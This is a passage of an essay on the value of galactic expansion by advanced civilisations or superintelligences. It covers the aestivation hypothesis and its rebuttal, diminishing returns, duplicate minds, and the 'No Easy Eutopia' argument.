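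Safety is another reason to expand. Spreading out protects against accidents, though this takes surprisingly few copies. Suppose that each copy of a mind has an even chance of failing in any century, independently of the others, and that the survivors replace whatever was lost. With n copies, the chance that all of them fail in the same century is 1/2^n. If the mind keeps 2 log₂ t copies in century t, starting with the second century, that chance is 1/t², and the chance of surviving forever is

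(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

After a billion centuries the mind would need only about 60 copies. It could fit them into a small part of one galaxy, provided no single disaster could destroy them all.

Protection against rivals could require far more territory. Sandberg and colleagues point out that staying at home is risky if other civilisations are expanding. Two large civilisations that met would have nearly equal resources, but a civilisation that had never left its own star would be badly outmatched by a large one.

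### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues propose that advanced civilisations have already claimed large regions of space and are now asleep. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer. They agree with Smart that advanced civilisations soon have little left to learn from the present universe, writing that they have mostly "seen it all". In Smart's account, civilisations then leave ordinary space rather than claiming it and waiting.

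They would wait because the minimum energy for erasing a bit, kT ln 2, falls as the universe cools. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. If dark energy stays constant, in about 1.4 trillion years the radiation will cool to the limit that Krauss and Starkman described, and a joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. By this estimate, the mass and energy of the Earth alone could eventually power more computation than would be possible today by burning everything in the observable universe.

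Like Smart, Sandberg and colleagues need an answer to Brin's principle, since their explanation fails if even one civilisation stays awake. They suggest that a sleeping civilisation would leave machines on guard to stop newcomers from wasting its resources. It would also want to prevent matter from escaping into the space between galaxies, so astronomers could look for signs that something is suppressing these losses. They could also look for galaxies that somebody has moved closer together. None have been seen, which suggests that nobody nearby is trying to gather as much mass as possible in one place.

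Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the case for waiting rests on a mistake. It assumes that computers must dump their waste entropy into the background radiation. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and a civilisation can use the difference between any two of them to erase bits. If S is the entropy that these objects have now and S_max is the most they could have at the same energy, then, in natural units,

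bits it can erase = (S_max − S) / ln 2

The temperature of the background does not appear in this formula, so a civilisation that could compute reversibly would gain nothing by sleeping first. Waiting would pay only after it had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every temperature difference inside it. Suppose that this matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and that the background has cooled to T. The civilisation could then erase

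(C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)) bits

If it waited until the background was a hundred times colder than the matter, the second bracket would be about 94. If it used each tiny temperature difference as soon as it appeared, the total would be close to zero.

Even at that stage, the civilisation could delay sleeping by building large insulated boxes and trapping radiation in them, which would give it a new temperature difference to use. Bennett and colleagues therefore regard the cooling of the universe as an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, including inert matter. Even a barren planet of no scientific interest could provide material for the walls of the boxes.

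### Something to study and something to build with

The sameness of the universe matters much more to a superintelligence that wants to study it than to one that wants to build with it. A second sheet of blank paper teaches a reader nothing, but it is useful to a writer, who prefers the sheets to be alike.

A mind that wanted to study the universe could send small probes to a sample of galaxies and leave nearly all the matter where it was. It would have good reason to preserve inhabited planets. It would also want its probes to report back, which by Ord's figures limits it to about two billion galaxies. If the sample showed that the rest were much the same, it could stop exploring.

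A superintelligence that wanted to build things could use all 20 billion galaxies within reach, however dull they were, but how much it gained would depend on what it was building. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the expansion of space will eventually cut distant parts of a civilisation off from one another. This loss of contact would not matter to a civilisation that valued happiness or beauty wherever they occurred, but one that valued knowledge all its members could share would gain little by settling far beyond its own supercluster.

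A civilisation could instead bring the matter home. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could multiply the mass of its home supercluster by about 2,700, but would lose or burn more than 90% of the mass within reach. If it could not use gas or dark matter to power the move, the gain would be about a hundred times smaller.

Even if a superintelligence used more matter for computing, it might not make many more discoveries. If it searched for proofs by brute force, ten billion times as much computing power would let it check candidate proofs only 33 bits longer, or about four characters of text. A cleverer method might gain far more.

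If the universe is dull, a superintelligence that wants to explore has little reason to settle most of it. Dullness hardly affects the reasons of one that wants to build. Whether that one should settle another galaxy depends on how much value the galaxy would add.

### The hundredth film and the hundredth life

Suppose the builders filled distant galaxies with people who led good but very similar lives. Most of us would pay nowhere near a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times as to see it once, or to save a hundred strangers as to save one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, has compared these two reactions. People call the first boredom and see nothing wrong with it, but they call the second scope insensitivity, which Yudkowsky treats as an error in arithmetic even though he defends boredom as precious. Dai asks what justifies the difference, and he suspects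 that scope insensitivity, like boredom, is an adaptation, since it begins with numbers as small as two.

One reply is that the comparison is a poor one because a single viewer sits through all hundred showings of the film, whereas each stranger has a life that matters to him or her, however many other people there are. Showing the film once to each of a hundred people would be a closer match, and the hundredth person would enjoy it as much as the first. Saving a hundred strangers would be like watching one film a hundred times only if the rescuer cared about nothing except the warm feeling afterwards.

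This reply works better for saving lives than for creating them. A drowning stranger wants to live, but if nobody settles a distant galaxy, nobody exists there to miss the life they might have had. Philosophers disagree about whether an extra happy life makes the world better even so.

Another reply concerns the size of the numbers. Suppose that the value of a population really does flatten out, and grows only with the square root of the number of people, N. Saving n people then adds

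√(N + n) − √N ≈ n / (2√N)

which is almost exactly proportional to n as long as n is small compared with N. In a world of eight billion people, the hundredth life saved would be worth less than the first by only about one part in 160 million. We could therefore be right to count lives in simple proportion in every choice we ever face, and the rule could still fail for a population spread across billions of galaxies. Everyday moral experience gives us very little help at that scale.

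### Whether a duplicate adds anything

The view that the value of lives simply adds up is hardest to defend when one life exactly repeats another. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would not increase the amount of pain, and there would seem to be nothing wrong with making the copy, which is hard to accept. He also argues that a computer built from unreliable parts, or one that does only some of its work twice, could produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

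*Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, starts from the same strong intuition that duplicating a conscious mind gives exactly two minds. Pruss argues that this intuition causes trouble for functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have parts that play the right roles. Functionalism implies that there are at least two minds, but he thinks it also implies that there are more than two.

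Even if Bostrom is right, the second experience might be worth less than the first. Someone who values variety could accept that a repeated happy life contains as much happiness as the original and still think it adds little to the world. She would find it harder to say this about pain, because the second victim suffers as much as the first. She would also have trouble if space is infinite and already contains every possible life many times over, because if copies added nothing, nobody could improve the universe by living well.

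On a view that discounts repeated happiness but counts all suffering in full, settling distant galaxies could make the universe much worse unless the settlers had almost eliminated suffering first. Suppose that in one galaxy the suffering matters a thousandth as much as the happiness. Ten billion similar galaxies would contain ten billion times as much suffering. If the value of happiness grew only with the square root of its amount, that value would be 100,000 times as great, and the suffering would outweigh the happiness a hundred to one.

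### Running out of ways to be interesting

Very large populations may also make it harder for anyone to be interesting. *Book Review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that Bostrom spends many pages of *Deep Utopia* on whether long lives and astronomical numbers of people would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. The reviewer was left unsure what kind of interestingness he valued.

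How much more interesting a larger population would be depends a lot on what makes a person or a life interesting. If a person is interesting only when she is better at something than everyone before her, and people arrive in random order, a population of ten billion would include about 24 record-breakers at any one skill, and a population ten billion times larger would include about 47. If instead the number of different kinds of life grew with population as the number of different words grows with the length of text in Butler's *Odyssey*, the larger population would contain 100,000 times as many kinds.

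People can also be interesting to those around them without being unique in the universe. The best poet in one galaxy would lose nothing if a better one lived in a galaxy that no message could reach. Isolation might therefore preserve people's chances to be interesting, and Smart thinks civilisations might avoid sending messages for the same reason.

### Ten billion galaxies under three rules

We can see how much is at stake by comparing a civilisation that stays in one galaxy with one that settles ten billion, about half of those within reach. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars and we measure resources R in stars, the first civilisation has R = 10^11 and the second has R = 10^21. Value might grow in proportion to R, to its square root, or to its logarithm. In the logarithmic case, we set value equal to log₁₀ R, so a civilisation with one star has a value of zero.

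| Value grows with | Value of ten billion galaxies compared with one | Chance of success needed to gamble the home galaxy on the rest | Value kept by a civilisation that uses 1% of the ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 10 billion times | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Square root of resources | 100,000 times | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Logarithm of resources | 1.9 times | 52% | 90% |

The gamble in the third column leads either to all ten billion galaxies or to nothing. If value is proportional to resources, the civilisation should take the gamble even at terrible odds, because almost all the value is in the distant galaxies. If value grows with the square root of resources, the result changes little, since 99.999% of the value still lies outside the home galaxy. Distant settlement is a modest bonus only if value grows with the logarithm of resources. In that case, a civilisation should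 usually refuse to risk its own galaxy for the others.

The logarithmic figures depend on where one sets the zero point. If it is the sunlight that falls on the Earth, instead of a star's whole output, the ten billion galaxies are worth only 1.5 times as much as one, and the gamble needs a 67% chance of success.

It also matters whether a rule applies to the whole universe or to each community separately. Suppose value grows with the square root of resources within each galaxy, because people there tire of repetition, but the galaxies have no contact. Adding up ten billion such galaxies gives ten billion times the value of one, just as it would if value were proportional to resources. To avoid this result, one has to believe that sameness between galaxies reduces their value even when nobody could ever notice it.

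Under any of these rules, a civilisation has little reason to hurry. At Ord's rate of three galaxies lost per year, a year's delay loses about one part in seven billion of the total value if value is proportional to resources, and less under the other rules. Waiting would be worthwhile if an extra year of preparation reduced the chance of total failure by more than that. Sandberg and colleagues similarly argue that dealing with early risks is more important when the future is more valuable.

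### How hard it is to get most of the value

The last column of the table bears on an argument about what people should work on now. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) divides the value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would leave the future nearly worthless, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid one. Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the best possible value. Making survival certain would multiply the expected value by 1.25, but making a surviving future as good as possible would multiply it by ten.

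A low figure for Flourishing is plausible only if good futures usually fall far short of the best one. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, calls ethical views "fussy" if they make a near-best future hard to reach. A view that treats value as proportional to resources is fussy, because a happy civilisation that used 1% of the available galaxies would get only 1% of the possible value. Views on which value levels off as resources grow can be much less fussy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very implausible that value grows faster than resources.

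A future could also lose most of its value for reasons unrelated to its size. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* suggests treating value as the product of many factors, so a very low score on any one makes the total low. A future that scored 90% on each of ten factors would achieve only 35% of the possible value. If variety were one of the factors, as Yudkowsky's view of boredom implies, a civilisation that filled every galaxy with the same happy life would achieve almost none of the possible value.

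One common-sense objection is that a very large population of free and happy people sounds close to as good as a future could be, even if they leave most galaxies empty. Another is that the factors may not multiply. A world without music would lose whatever music contributes, but its people could still enjoy their friendships.

A demanding standard doesn't make success unlikely either. The companion piece *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also published by the research organisation Forethought, makes this point. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

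Flourishing could also be low because the best possible future is so large. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human lives, but easy to imagine millions more people. Shulman and Bostrom add that digital minds might get far more benefit than humans from the same resources. If so, a civilisation could enormously increase the value of its future by using one galaxy better, before settling a second.
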